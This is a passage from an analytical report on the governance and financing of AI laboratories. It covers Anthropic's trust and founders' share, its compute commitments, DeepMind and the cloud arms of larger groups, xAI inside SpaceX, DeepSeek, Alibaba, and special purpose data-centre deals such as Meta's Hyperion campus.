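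The founders' share will eventually expire. Libnanews reports that if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes the share back without payment after another 450 days. The remaining founders could therefore keep the share's votes for about 18 months after their number falls below three. After that, the trust would keep its four seats and Class A holders would elect the other three directors. The employees' Class E shares would expire at the same time as the founders' share.

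Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. According to The Standard, the board will also divide at that point into three groups with three-year terms, which should make it harder for outside shareholders to replace directors quickly. So the trust may be most powerful long after Anthropic has signed its largest compute contracts and released many more models.

### Revenue, cash and dividends

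Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, with revenue of $16.3 billion and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. It lost about $1.7 billion from operations in the first quarter, then made $974 million in the second, its first quarterly operating profit.

Anthropic returned to a loss of $567 million in the third quarter, even though revenue rose by 47% to $17 billion. It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion for compute rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

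Press reports put Anthropic's cash at $112 billion or $131 billion, depending on whether they included short-term investments. At the end of June, it had $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. By the end of September, cash had fallen to $95.6 billion and investments had risen to $36.3 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The combined total was almost unchanged at $131.9 billion.

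Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion of capital by June. It raised no more in the third quarter and did not draw down its reserves. Since its founding, it has used up only about $9 billion of investors' money.

Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Even if it did, the dividend would not give the trust any control over the budget, because Class T shares have no financial rights. For the same reason, the trust has no financial interest in faster growth, unlike the OpenAI Foundation.

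### Compute commitments of $895 billion

The amounts for individual suppliers come from different versions of the prospectus, and some are maximums:

| Supplier | Commitment | Version or terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, in the September draft |
| Google | $121.3 billion | November filing, up from $114.5 billion in October |
| SpaceXAI and Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | October filing |
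| Amazon | $110 billion | Payable regardless of use |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Rental of Nvidia chips until 2033 and 2034 |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Payable regardless of use |

These add up to about $630 billion, close to Kahawatungu's total of $637 billion for the contracts Anthropic names in the October filing. SpaceXAI appeared as xAI in Reuters' report on the September draft. The October figure is higher than the $84.5 billion in that draft at least partly because it also covers Nvidia.

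The November filing gives the fullest total, about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 September or signed afterwards. Nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The total is $258 billion more than Kahawatungu's, presumably because it includes other suppliers and later contracts. Zvi estimated roughly $800 billion from the October version, in which Anthropic had left the total blank.

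The filing's table of contractual obligations gives a smaller figure of about $320 billion, of which $313.8 billion is purchase commitments, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). The other $575 billion of the full total is probably mostly contracts signed after September and leases that have not started, which companies usually leave out of such tables. The press figure of $417 billion counts only leases. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount, which neither total includes. These could bring its compute spending to more than $1 trillion.

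Commitments can also grow faster than a trust can review them. Google's figure rose by $6.8 billion between two filings made a week apart. Trustees who first learned of such an increase from the second filing would be too late to stop it.

### How much compute the business can pay for

Anthropic's customers have paid for most of the compute it has used so far in 2026. In the first nine months of the year, it had revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute. Its other expenses left $17.5 billion of revenue, enough to cover 93% of the compute bill. Excluding non-cash expenses, such as pay in shares, and similar items, Anthropic reported an operating profit of $4.1 billion, so revenue more than covered its compute on that measure.

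The coming bills are much larger. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its other costs, excluding the donation charge, stay at the third-quarter level, it would need about $92 billion in revenue to pay for everything, roughly a third above that rate. This seems achievable for a company whose sales grew by 47% in one quarter, though five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

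After that, Anthropic depends on continued growth or on its reserves. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030. After the first year, these payments average about $116 billion a year. The two share sales of November 2026 could bring Anthropic's cash and investments to $239 billion, although the figure may be lower because existing stockholders were to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. Even $239 billion would cover only a little over half of the $447.5 billion.

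Share sales have therefore paid for little of the compute Anthropic has used, but they have helped it commit to far more than its present income can support. They also reduce the outside scrutiny that Jensen expected fast-growing companies to face, because Anthropic can now go several years without raising more money, unless its growth stalls. Its share price may fall if investors dislike a contract, but they cannot block the contract by withholding funds, because Anthropic already has the money.

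The third-quarter loss shows why the trust might hesitate to delay long contracts. If Anthropic has too little compute under contract when demand rises, it has to rent more at short notice and at a higher price. The trust could reduce this problem by agreeing a limit on new commitments in advance, so that managers could quickly sign contracts within it.

### Does the founders' share protect the mission?

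Anthropic justifies the founders' share by arguing that investors in a listed company may put profit ahead of safety. The trust elects most of the directors but has no vote on general stockholder matters. Without the founders' share, public investors would elect the other three directors and decide those matters. Anthropic told investors that the founders' control could hinder an unwanted merger or takeover offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. A merger normally needs the support of both the board and the stockholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block one.

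The founders also have to agree among themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the power. Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Amodei showed some willingness, at least in principle, to put caution ahead of growth when he urged the industry in September 2026 to slow down so that safety research could catch up. But Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do too, and that its main business plan is to use AI to improve AI.

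The case against the founders' share is that it strengthens the people the trust is supposed to supervise. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chair of the board. Because Anthropic is a controlled company, its nominating committee does not have to be independent, and the company has used this exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on it. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, while each founder holds about $20 billion of its shares and could lose much of that if the company delayed an important model.

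The need for employees' support limits the founders, but perhaps only weakly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, almost all of his staff took his side. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors at the time that the same thing could not happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine it happening. If the Class T directors dismissed Amodei and most employees supported him, the founders might have the votes to overrule the trust and the staff to start a rival company.

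The founders' share is a good defence against outside investors but does little to protect Anthropic from its founders' own mistakes. Only the trust can correct those, and its main power is to replace directors, the step most likely to turn the founders and staff against it. The trust would be stronger if it could delay a model release or a very large compute contract for a fixed period. The trustees could then ask for more evidence without threatening anyone's job.

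## AI laboratories and cloud arms inside larger groups

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models. Alphabet, the listed group that owns Google, controls it completely and funds it largely from advertising. DeepMind has no outside shareholders and no trust or foundation above it. The AI teams at Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are in much the same position.

Headquarters has little need for reserved powers over such a team, because it authorises a division's spending and can expect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to put the parent first. It also decides how many of the group's chips a laboratory may use and when the laboratory releases a model. In October 2026 Alphabet announced a model called Gemini 4 Carbon and initially limited it to selected cybersecurity defenders, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Alphabet did not need a trustee's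 consent to set that limit and can lift it without one.

A cloud arm, the part of a group that rents out computers, has no legal claim to the billions it earns if it is a division. It may still have more bargaining power than a laboratory with no customers of its own, as DeepMind was for most of its history.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind began in London in 2010. It raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, or $400 million according to the technology site Sifted. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, under which DeepMind would operate separately from Google.

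Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. It did not name the members, so outsiders could not tell whether the board ever met or had the power to block a use.

DeepMind operated separately but still depended on Alphabet financially. It lost £477 million in 2019, and another Alphabet company waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. It reported profits in 2020 and 2021, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research. Such profits give a laboratory little independence, because its parent is the main customer and can influence the price.

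DeepMind's senior managers spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They wanted an independent legal structure, like a nonprofit's, for their most sensitive research because they believed a single company should not control the powerful AI they were trying to build (Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021)). Another option was a partial spin-out. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

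Alphabet had good reason to refuse. It would probably have had to keep paying for a laboratory it could no longer direct, and it might have lost the right to use the results. DeepMind had no other source of money on that scale, so its managers could not offer to cover its costs. Their main leverage was that they and their staff could leave.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its internal AI laboratory, because it was racing other large companies to build AI products. Until then, Sifted reports, DeepMind had worked largely independently, with access to its parent's money and hardware and the freedom to pursue long-term research. Hassabis led the combined laboratory, so DeepMind's managers gained staff and influence within Google but lost some independence.

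That distance may have shrunk again in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and does not hold a separate title as head of DeepMind. For *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan (2026) spoke to engineers who feared that the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy under the new structure.

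DeepMind's lack of outside revenue weakened its position, but Alphabet owned all the shares and could have refused a spin-out even if DeepMind had been highly profitable. Revenue would have helped mainly by making separation affordable and giving outside investors a reason to back it.

Alphabet has been more flexible with a unit less central to its business. In 2021 DeepMind spun out Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. Isomorphic remained under Alphabet's control but raised $600 million in a 2025 round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Two cases do not establish a rule, but they suggest that a parent's willingness to give a unit more independence depends partly on how much the rest of the group needs its work.

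Staff can still leave, which limits what headquarters can do. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a co-inventor of the protein-folding system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that the reasons for such departures included aggressive recruitment, frustration at falling behind in coding, and the chance to own shares in rivals before they went public. A wholly owned laboratory cannot easily match the offer of such shares. It can pay researchers in the parent's stock, but that stock's value also depends on advertising and the group's other businesses.

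### Cloud arms and the money they earn

Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have the revenue that DeepMind lacked. The table gives their results for July to September 2026, as reported by IBTimes UK, CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* and Amazon (2026). The spending plans for Microsoft and Amazon come from The Tribune's *Microsoft revenue rises 19% to USD 92.3 billion as cloud growth accelerates* (2026) and Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). Free cash flow here means cash from operations minus capital spending, a simpler measure than Jensen's.

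| | Google Cloud (Alphabet) | Azure (Microsoft) | AWS (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue in the quarter | $30.7 billion | $33.2 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Growth in a year | 103% | 48% | 39% |
| Group's planned capital spending, 2026 | $195–205 billion | About $170 billion | $220 billion |
| Group's free cash flow | −$9.1 billion in the quarter | $18.6 billion in the quarter | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |

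These cloud arms are profitable, but they probably could not pay for the groups' expansion alone. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion, about 22% of Alphabet's capital spending of $51.4 billion in the same quarter. AWS made $17.8 billion, almost two-thirds of Amazon's total operating profit. At that rate it would make $71 billion a year, about a third of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026. These comparisons slightly understate what the cloud arms could pay for, because operating profit is lower than cash earnings and some of the spending is for other businesses. But the gap is large, and the rest of the group has to help fill it with its own cash or by borrowing.

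Alphabet already depends partly on outside money. During the quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. It still ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, so it could have kept building for some time even if investors had refused to lend. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects capital spending to rise significantly again in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

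### Dividing scarce chips

A group with plenty of cash can still be short of chips, and any chip its in-house laboratory then uses is one its cloud arm cannot rent out. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October 2026 that customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could supply. Suppliers had also delivered some capacity late, which helps explain why Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter rather than the $50 billion it had forecast.

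Suppose a laboratory wants 100,000 chips for a year. Each chip costs the group $1.50 an hour to own and run, and customers would pay $3 an hour to rent it. A year's use would cost the group about $1.3 billion, but renting the chips out would bring in about $2.6 billion. If headquarters charges the laboratory only the cost, the laboratory's budget leaves out the $1.3 billion profit that the group gives up. Charging the market price would include that profit, but the laboratory would look twice as expensive, and its managers would have to show that their research is worth more than customers would pay for the chips.

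A parent company does not always put its cloud customers first when it allocates chips. In January 2026 Hood told investors that Microsoft first supplied its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then its research and development teams, and that Azure's customers received what remained. She said Azure's growth would have exceeded 40% if it had received all the AI chips that came into service over the previous two quarters. Hood had a reason to blame supply for growth that disappointed investors, but she was also admitting that Microsoft had chosen to slow one of its most valuable businesses.

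Long cloud contracts can take away a parent company's choice between giving chips to its own laboratory and renting them to customers. By September 2026 Microsoft's commercial customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue, some of it for software rather than computing. Once a cloud arm has promised capacity to a customer, the parent cannot give those chips to its laboratory without breaking the contract. If a data centre opens late, the parent can more easily make the laboratory wait than its customers, because the laboratory cannot sue. A parent that wants to protect its research needs to set aside chips before the cloud arm sells their capacity, or limit how much the cloud arm can promise.

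Many of a cloud arm's customers, such as Anthropic, compete with the group's own AI laboratory. Amazon's Bedrock service now also sells access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A cloud arm can therefore prosper while the group's own models do badly. Its managers have reason to supply a rival that pays well, and the group's executives may agree if they have lost confidence in their laboratory.

Meta has had no cloud arm of this kind, so its laboratory has competed for chips with the group's advertising and social media systems but not with paying cloud customers. Meta reportedly plans to sell compute as well, though Amazon also lists it among the companies that have signed new agreements with AWS. Renting out compute would give Meta a use for its data centres if its models failed to attract customers. It would also make large building plans easier to defend to investors, since managers could say that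 someone else would rent any chips the laboratory did not need. But the laboratory could find chips harder to get, because headquarters would know how much it could earn by renting them out.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. xAI had acquired the social network X in March 2025. Musk controlled all three companies, so SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines their past results as if they had already been one group.

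AI accounted for $12.7 billion of the combined SpaceX group's $20.7 billion in capital spending in 2025, or 61%. Its share rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026 and 84% in the third, when it accounted for $16.4 billion of $19.6 billion, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026).

CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* (2026) reported that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was subsidising much of this spending. But xAI was still a separate company in 2025 and raised its own money, and the combined accounts make it look as though Starlink was already supporting it.

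Even after xAI merged with SpaceX, Starlink could pay for only a small part of the AI division's spending. In the first quarter of 2026, the division that includes Starlink earned $2.1 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, and spent $1.3 billion on equipment, which left about $0.8 billion. The AI division lost $0.6 billion on the same measure and spent $7.7 billion on equipment, so it needed $8.3 billion, more than ten times that surplus. SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion during the quarter, even though it raised $7.1 billion through financing. SpaceX now raised the money for xAI, but most of it still came from outside investors and lenders.

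SpaceX's AI division is now closer to a cloud arm than to a laboratory. Its revenue rose from $818 million in the first quarter to $7.6 billion in the third, mostly from renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. Its own model, Grok, competes with those of some of these tenants, but Sriram describes SpaceX's AI software as overshadowed by its rivals.

SpaceX can take back some of this capacity fairly quickly. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their contract at 90 days' notice, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026). Musk could therefore return the chips to Grok sooner than a cloud arm with a ten-year contract could return chips to its group's laboratory. But the tenants can leave just as quickly, and SpaceX would then have to find new ones or pay for the data centres itself.

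The broker Hargreaves Lansdown reported in *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) that SpaceX's AI division became profitable in the third quarter. The group as a whole still spent $10 billion more cash than it took in, and it expected capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. The broker calculated that SpaceX would need to raise more money within six months and, on an optimistic view, might fund itself by 2028. Until then, investors and lenders can limit its spending plans by refusing to supply more cash.

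SpaceX's public shareholders have little voting power. The Class A shares sold to the public carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. According to the prospectus, Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Class B holders elect a majority of the board, and both classes vote together on the remaining directors, so Musk can choose every director. Removing Musk himself would require a vote of the Class B shares, of which he held 93.6% before the listing, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the prospectus.

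SpaceX planned to sell about 556 million shares at $135 each, or $75 billion of stock. By a calculation from the prospectus, those shares have less than 1% of the votes. Musk can already vote 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned, with about a fifth of all votes. He earns most of them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on market value and on building enormous data centres beyond Earth, so he has a personal reason to favour spending on compute in space.

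The new shareholders had little say over how SpaceX used their money. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the proceeds to repaying debts held by Valor Equity Partners, X Corp and xAI investors, and to buying radio spectrum from EchoStar. That left less than $18 billion for new AI infrastructure.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, is an affiliate of the hedge fund High-Flyer because Liang Wenfeng controls both. DeepSeek had no cloud arm when Liang founded it in 2023. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips, and it paid for the laboratory's early work. In 2024 Liang said DeepSeek's problem was access to advanced chips rather than money, and he had no immediate plan to raise capital. The laboratory still had no outside investors in January 2025, when its R1 model became famous.

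This gave Liang unusual freedom. He could publish the weights of DeepSeek's models without having to convince head-office executives or venture capitalists that doing so would make money. No one at High-Flyer could overrule him, so its funding was not a check on DeepSeek the way Alphabet's funding was on DeepMind.

A hedge fund's income limits what its AI laboratory can build. Most of the money the fund manages belongs to its clients, so only its fees and its owners' capital can pay for AI. A fund that manages $10 billion, charges 1% a year plus 20% of profits, and makes a 20% return in a year collects $500 million before paying its own costs. Alphabet's capital spending averaged slightly more than that per day in the third quarter of 2026. A bad year in the markets could also cut the laboratory's budget even when its research was going well, the kind of dependence that Lamont looked for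 in oil companies.

If DeepSeek needs more money than High-Flyer can provide, it will have to earn more from customers or bring in investors. Liang could keep most of the votes and still have to explain to investors why DeepSeek gives its models away.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, came close to spinning off Alibaba Cloud, which had many paying customers. In March 2023 Alibaba said it would reorganise into six businesses that could raise their own money, and in May it announced that it would distribute all of Alibaba Cloud to its shareholders. Alibaba Cloud would then have had its own listed shares, and headquarters could no longer have moved the cloud arm's cash to another business.

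In November 2023, Alibaba cancelled its plan to spin off its cloud arm. It said that wider US restrictions on exports of advanced chips had made the arm's prospects uncertain, and that a spin-off might not increase shareholder value as intended. This explanation is plausible, since a cloud company that cannot be sure of buying chips is hard to value. But Alibaba had also changed its chief executive that September, and the new management may have wanted to keep a business that was becoming central to its AI plans.

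Alibaba has since paid for the expansion as a group. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That September it sold $3.2 billion of bonds that investors could convert into Alibaba shares, and set aside about 80% of the proceeds for cloud infrastructure. The bondholders have a claim on the whole group but no separate rights over Alibaba Cloud. This looks like Stein's winner-picking, helped by the group's ability to borrow. The cloud arm got more to spend than it might have raised alone, but Alibaba's board kept the decision to spend it.

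### Who can stop a spending plan

In all these groups, senior management can stop a laboratory's plan before anyone signs a contract. It is harder to find someone who can stop senior management:

| Group | Who can decide the board's membership | Main outside limit on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes in 2025 if they agree | Price of new debt and shares, but large cash reserves |
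| Meta | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 | Lenders |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with 82.4% of the votes at the listing | Lenders and buyers of new shares |
| Microsoft | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Late deliveries more than money |
| Amazon | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Lenders |
| Alibaba | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors, and shareholders vote on them | Supply of advanced chips |
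| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer's income and supply of chips |

Shareholders of Microsoft and Amazon could in principle replace a board that spent too much, but they would have to organise thousands of investors who disagree about AI, so the threat is credible only if results become very bad. Page and Brin could replace Alphabet's board much faster because they would not need to persuade anyone else. Founder control therefore does not always make overspending more likely, but it does make the decision depend on the judgment of one or two people, whose wealth is usually tied to the company.

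Outside shareholders can put some pressure on managers by selling their shares, because a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in stock. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 8% in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results, and Amazon's fell by more than 7%. Microsoft's rose by 2.6% after it reported more free cash flow than analysts had expected. The pressure is strongest on a group that needs new capital soon, such as SpaceX, and weakest on one with reserves like Alphabet's. Alphabet can also raise money without reducing its founders' control by selling Class C shares, which have no votes.

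Lawsuits are a poor way for shareholders to challenge a spending plan. In Delaware, where Alphabet is incorporated, the business judgment rule would normally protect a decision to build data centres. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was easier to challenge because Musk controlled both companies, but SpaceX is a Texas company, and its bylaws require arbitration of certain shareholder claims. In May 2026 the New York State and New York City comptrollers and the California public employees' pension fund wrote to oppose the arbitration clauses and the shares carrying ten votes each, and asked for an expiry date for the extra votes. SpaceX went ahead with its two classes of shares.

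A possible merger between SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's electric car company, may test what outside shareholders can obtain. In October 2026 Musk said that each company had formed a special committee of its board to consider it, that he could not take part in the committees' discussions, and that shareholders would have to approve any deal (Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026)). Musk's own votes could decide the result at SpaceX, so its other shareholders could block the merger only if the committee made it conditional on a separate majority of their votes.

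## Separate companies that finance data centres

The lenders that limit spending at groups such as Meta and SpaceX often lend to a special purpose company instead of to the group itself. That company rents a data centre or a batch of chips to the group, which gets the compute without borrowing, so a parent's veto over borrowing may not apply.

### Owners, lenders, tenants and guarantors

A typical deal works like this:

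1. Investors buy shares in the special purpose company. They take the first losses, and often supply only a small part of the money.
2. Lenders supply the rest, usually by buying bonds. They have a claim on the company and its site but not on the investors' other assets.
3. An AI developer signs a lease, often years before the site is ready.
4. A guarantor promises to cover some of the loss if the tenant leaves. The guarantor may be the tenant itself, the tenant's parent or a supplier.
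5. The tenant's rent pays any running costs first, then interest and repayments to the lenders. The investors receive whatever remains.

Under a residual value guarantee, the guarantor promises that the site will still be worth a stated amount when the tenant leaves. If it is worth less, the guarantor pays the difference, up to a limit. Lenders need this guarantee if the lease can end before the rent has repaid the debt.

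### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, that Meta had begun to build on its own. In October 2025, Meta announced that it was moving the campus into a joint venture (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% and Meta 20%, and the partners agreed to split development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions. These costs cover the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, so they appear to exclude the chips.

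Meta contributed its land and unfinished buildings to the venture, and Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The venture paid Meta about $3 billion in cash at the start.

Blue Owl's side raised much of its contribution by selling bonds to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and others. Meta's announcement did not give the amount. A press report quoted in anonymous notes on the site invest24 gave figures of more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. If those figures are right, lenders supplied over 90% of the outside money. The debt would also be larger than Blue Owl's share of the development costs, presumably because some of it has to cover interest until Meta starts paying rent.

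The leases begin in 2029, and each initially lasts four years. In its quarterly report for March 2026, Meta put its initial commitment at about $12.31 billion, which averages about $3.1 billion a year. Meta can renew for a total of up to 20 years, which would cost about $62 billion at the same rent. The trade publication Bisnow notes that leases of this kind normally last at least ten years.

Four years of rent cannot repay $27 billion of debt, so the lenders also need Meta to renew its leases or another tenant or buyer to take its place. Meta's guarantee protects them if neither happens. It covers the first 16 years of operation and has a threshold of about $28 billion, which falls over time. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions are met, Meta must pay any shortfall between the property's value and the threshold for that property. According to Bloomberg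 Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), this promise was the key detail in a bidding war among lenders.

Meta calculates that it could lose at most $45.99 billion on Hyperion, which is about 19 times the value of its stake on its balance sheet. The maximum consists of that $2.37 billion stake, the initial rent, the full guarantee and about $3.3 billion that Meta still has to contribute. Meta would lose this much only if the campus became worthless, and it considers a payment under the guarantee improbable.

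In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced a similar venture for a campus in El Paso, Texas. BlackRock's funds own 80%, and development costs are about $14 billion. The leases again last four years, with four options to extend. The debt is $12.5 billion, and the guarantee threshold is about $13 billion. At both sites the threshold seems to be slightly above the debt, which suggests the partners set it mainly to protect the lenders.

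### Why Meta does not report the venture's debts

US accounting rules have a special consolidation test for companies that have too little equity to operate without other financial support. Shareholders' votes are a poor guide to who controls such a company, because contracts may give more power to a tenant or manager. Another company must consolidate it if both of these conditions hold:

- The other company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the special purpose company's economic results.
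- It may have to absorb losses, or may receive benefits, that could be significant to the special purpose company.

Meta almost certainly meets the condition about losses, because it could lose tens of billions of dollars. It does not consolidate the venture because it concluded that it does not meet the condition about power. Meta manages the construction and the property, but it judged that the venture's results depend most on decisions about finding new tenants and selling buildings, which it says it does not have the power to direct. It therefore reports its stake in the venture but not the venture's assets and debts.

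Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, listed the decision not to consolidate the project as a key audit matter, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). Auditors use this label for especially difficult judgments, and it does not mean they disagree. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) objects that Meta knows how to run data centres, while Blue Owl is an investment company.

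Meta's argument is reasonable because its leases are short. The first four years of rent cover less than half of the development costs, so the investors' return depends heavily on what happens afterwards. But Meta decides whether to renew, and the venture needs new tenants only if Meta leaves. A different judgment about which decisions matter most could have put the whole campus on Meta's balance sheet without changing who owns it, uses it or pays for it.

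A tenant also has to report its own leases as liabilities, but only once they begin, and it normally leaves out renewals it is not reasonably certain to make. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not begun, compared with $58.75 billion of long-term debt. It had another $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contracts. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments for the end of September. If this counts the same things as the $237.67 billion, the total nearly doubled in six months. Meta disclosed these amounts in the notes to its accounts, but most of them were not included in its reported debt.

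### How xAI and SpaceX lease chips

xAI used a separate company to obtain chips. In January 2026, shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI, Apollo (2026) announced financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The fund was spending $5.4 billion on computing equipment, including Nvidia chips, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. Funds managed by Apollo, another investment firm, led $3.5 billion of the financing. Nvidia invested in the fund too, and so helped to pay for its own chips. The lease was "triple net", which means that the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent.

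After the merger, SpaceX guaranteed xAI's leases with Valor, which totalled more than $20 billion, according to JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reports that SpaceX treated some of these leases as failed sale-leasebacks. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back. If the seller keeps control of the asset, accounting rules don't recognise a sale, and the seller must report the money it received as a loan. JBizNews says that xAI's subsidiary kept operational control of the chips while Valor acted more like a lender, so about $9 billion appeared on SpaceX's balance sheet as debt.

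The leases also raised a conflict of interest, because Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's prospectus did not disclose whether he had stayed out of the board's approval of the three Valor deals. An expert quoted in the article warned that above-market rent could work as a "disguised dividend" to Gracias. The article does not prove that SpaceX overpaid, but a board is a weaker check on a contract when one of its members profits from the contract and outsiders cannot tell whether he took part in approving it.

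In October 2026, SpaceX agreed to a much larger lease, for about $40 billion of chips and related equipment, from a company managed by Apollo. *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* (Miller, 2026) reports that SpaceX called it the largest committed financing of its kind. The equipment will serve both xAI's Grok models and cloud customers. Elon Musk said SpaceX could obtain the financing because of its investment-grade standing and its revenue from Starlink and rocket launches (IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*). SpaceX's AI division therefore benefits from the rest of the group even if the group gives it no cash.

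secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of SpaceX's filing, gives the main terms. The equipment arrives in batches, each with its own lease of about five years. Every quarter, SpaceX pays one-twentieth of a batch's financed cost plus a fixed rate on the financing. Once all $40 billion of equipment has arrived, this comes to $8 billion a year before the fixed charge. By the end of each lease SpaceX will have repaid the whole cost, so the owner has little need of a residual value guarantee.

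### Stargate and the Nvidia guarantee

In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank (a Japanese investment group), Oracle (a software company) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investor) announced Stargate, a new company that was to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. SoftBank was responsible for raising the money and OpenAI for running the project.

Stargate has since become a collection of deals for particular sites. In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites in the United States, three to be developed with Oracle and two with SoftBank or its energy company, SB Energy. A parent therefore has to follow leases and loans for many sites, whereas a single Stargate board could have let it review the whole plan in one place.

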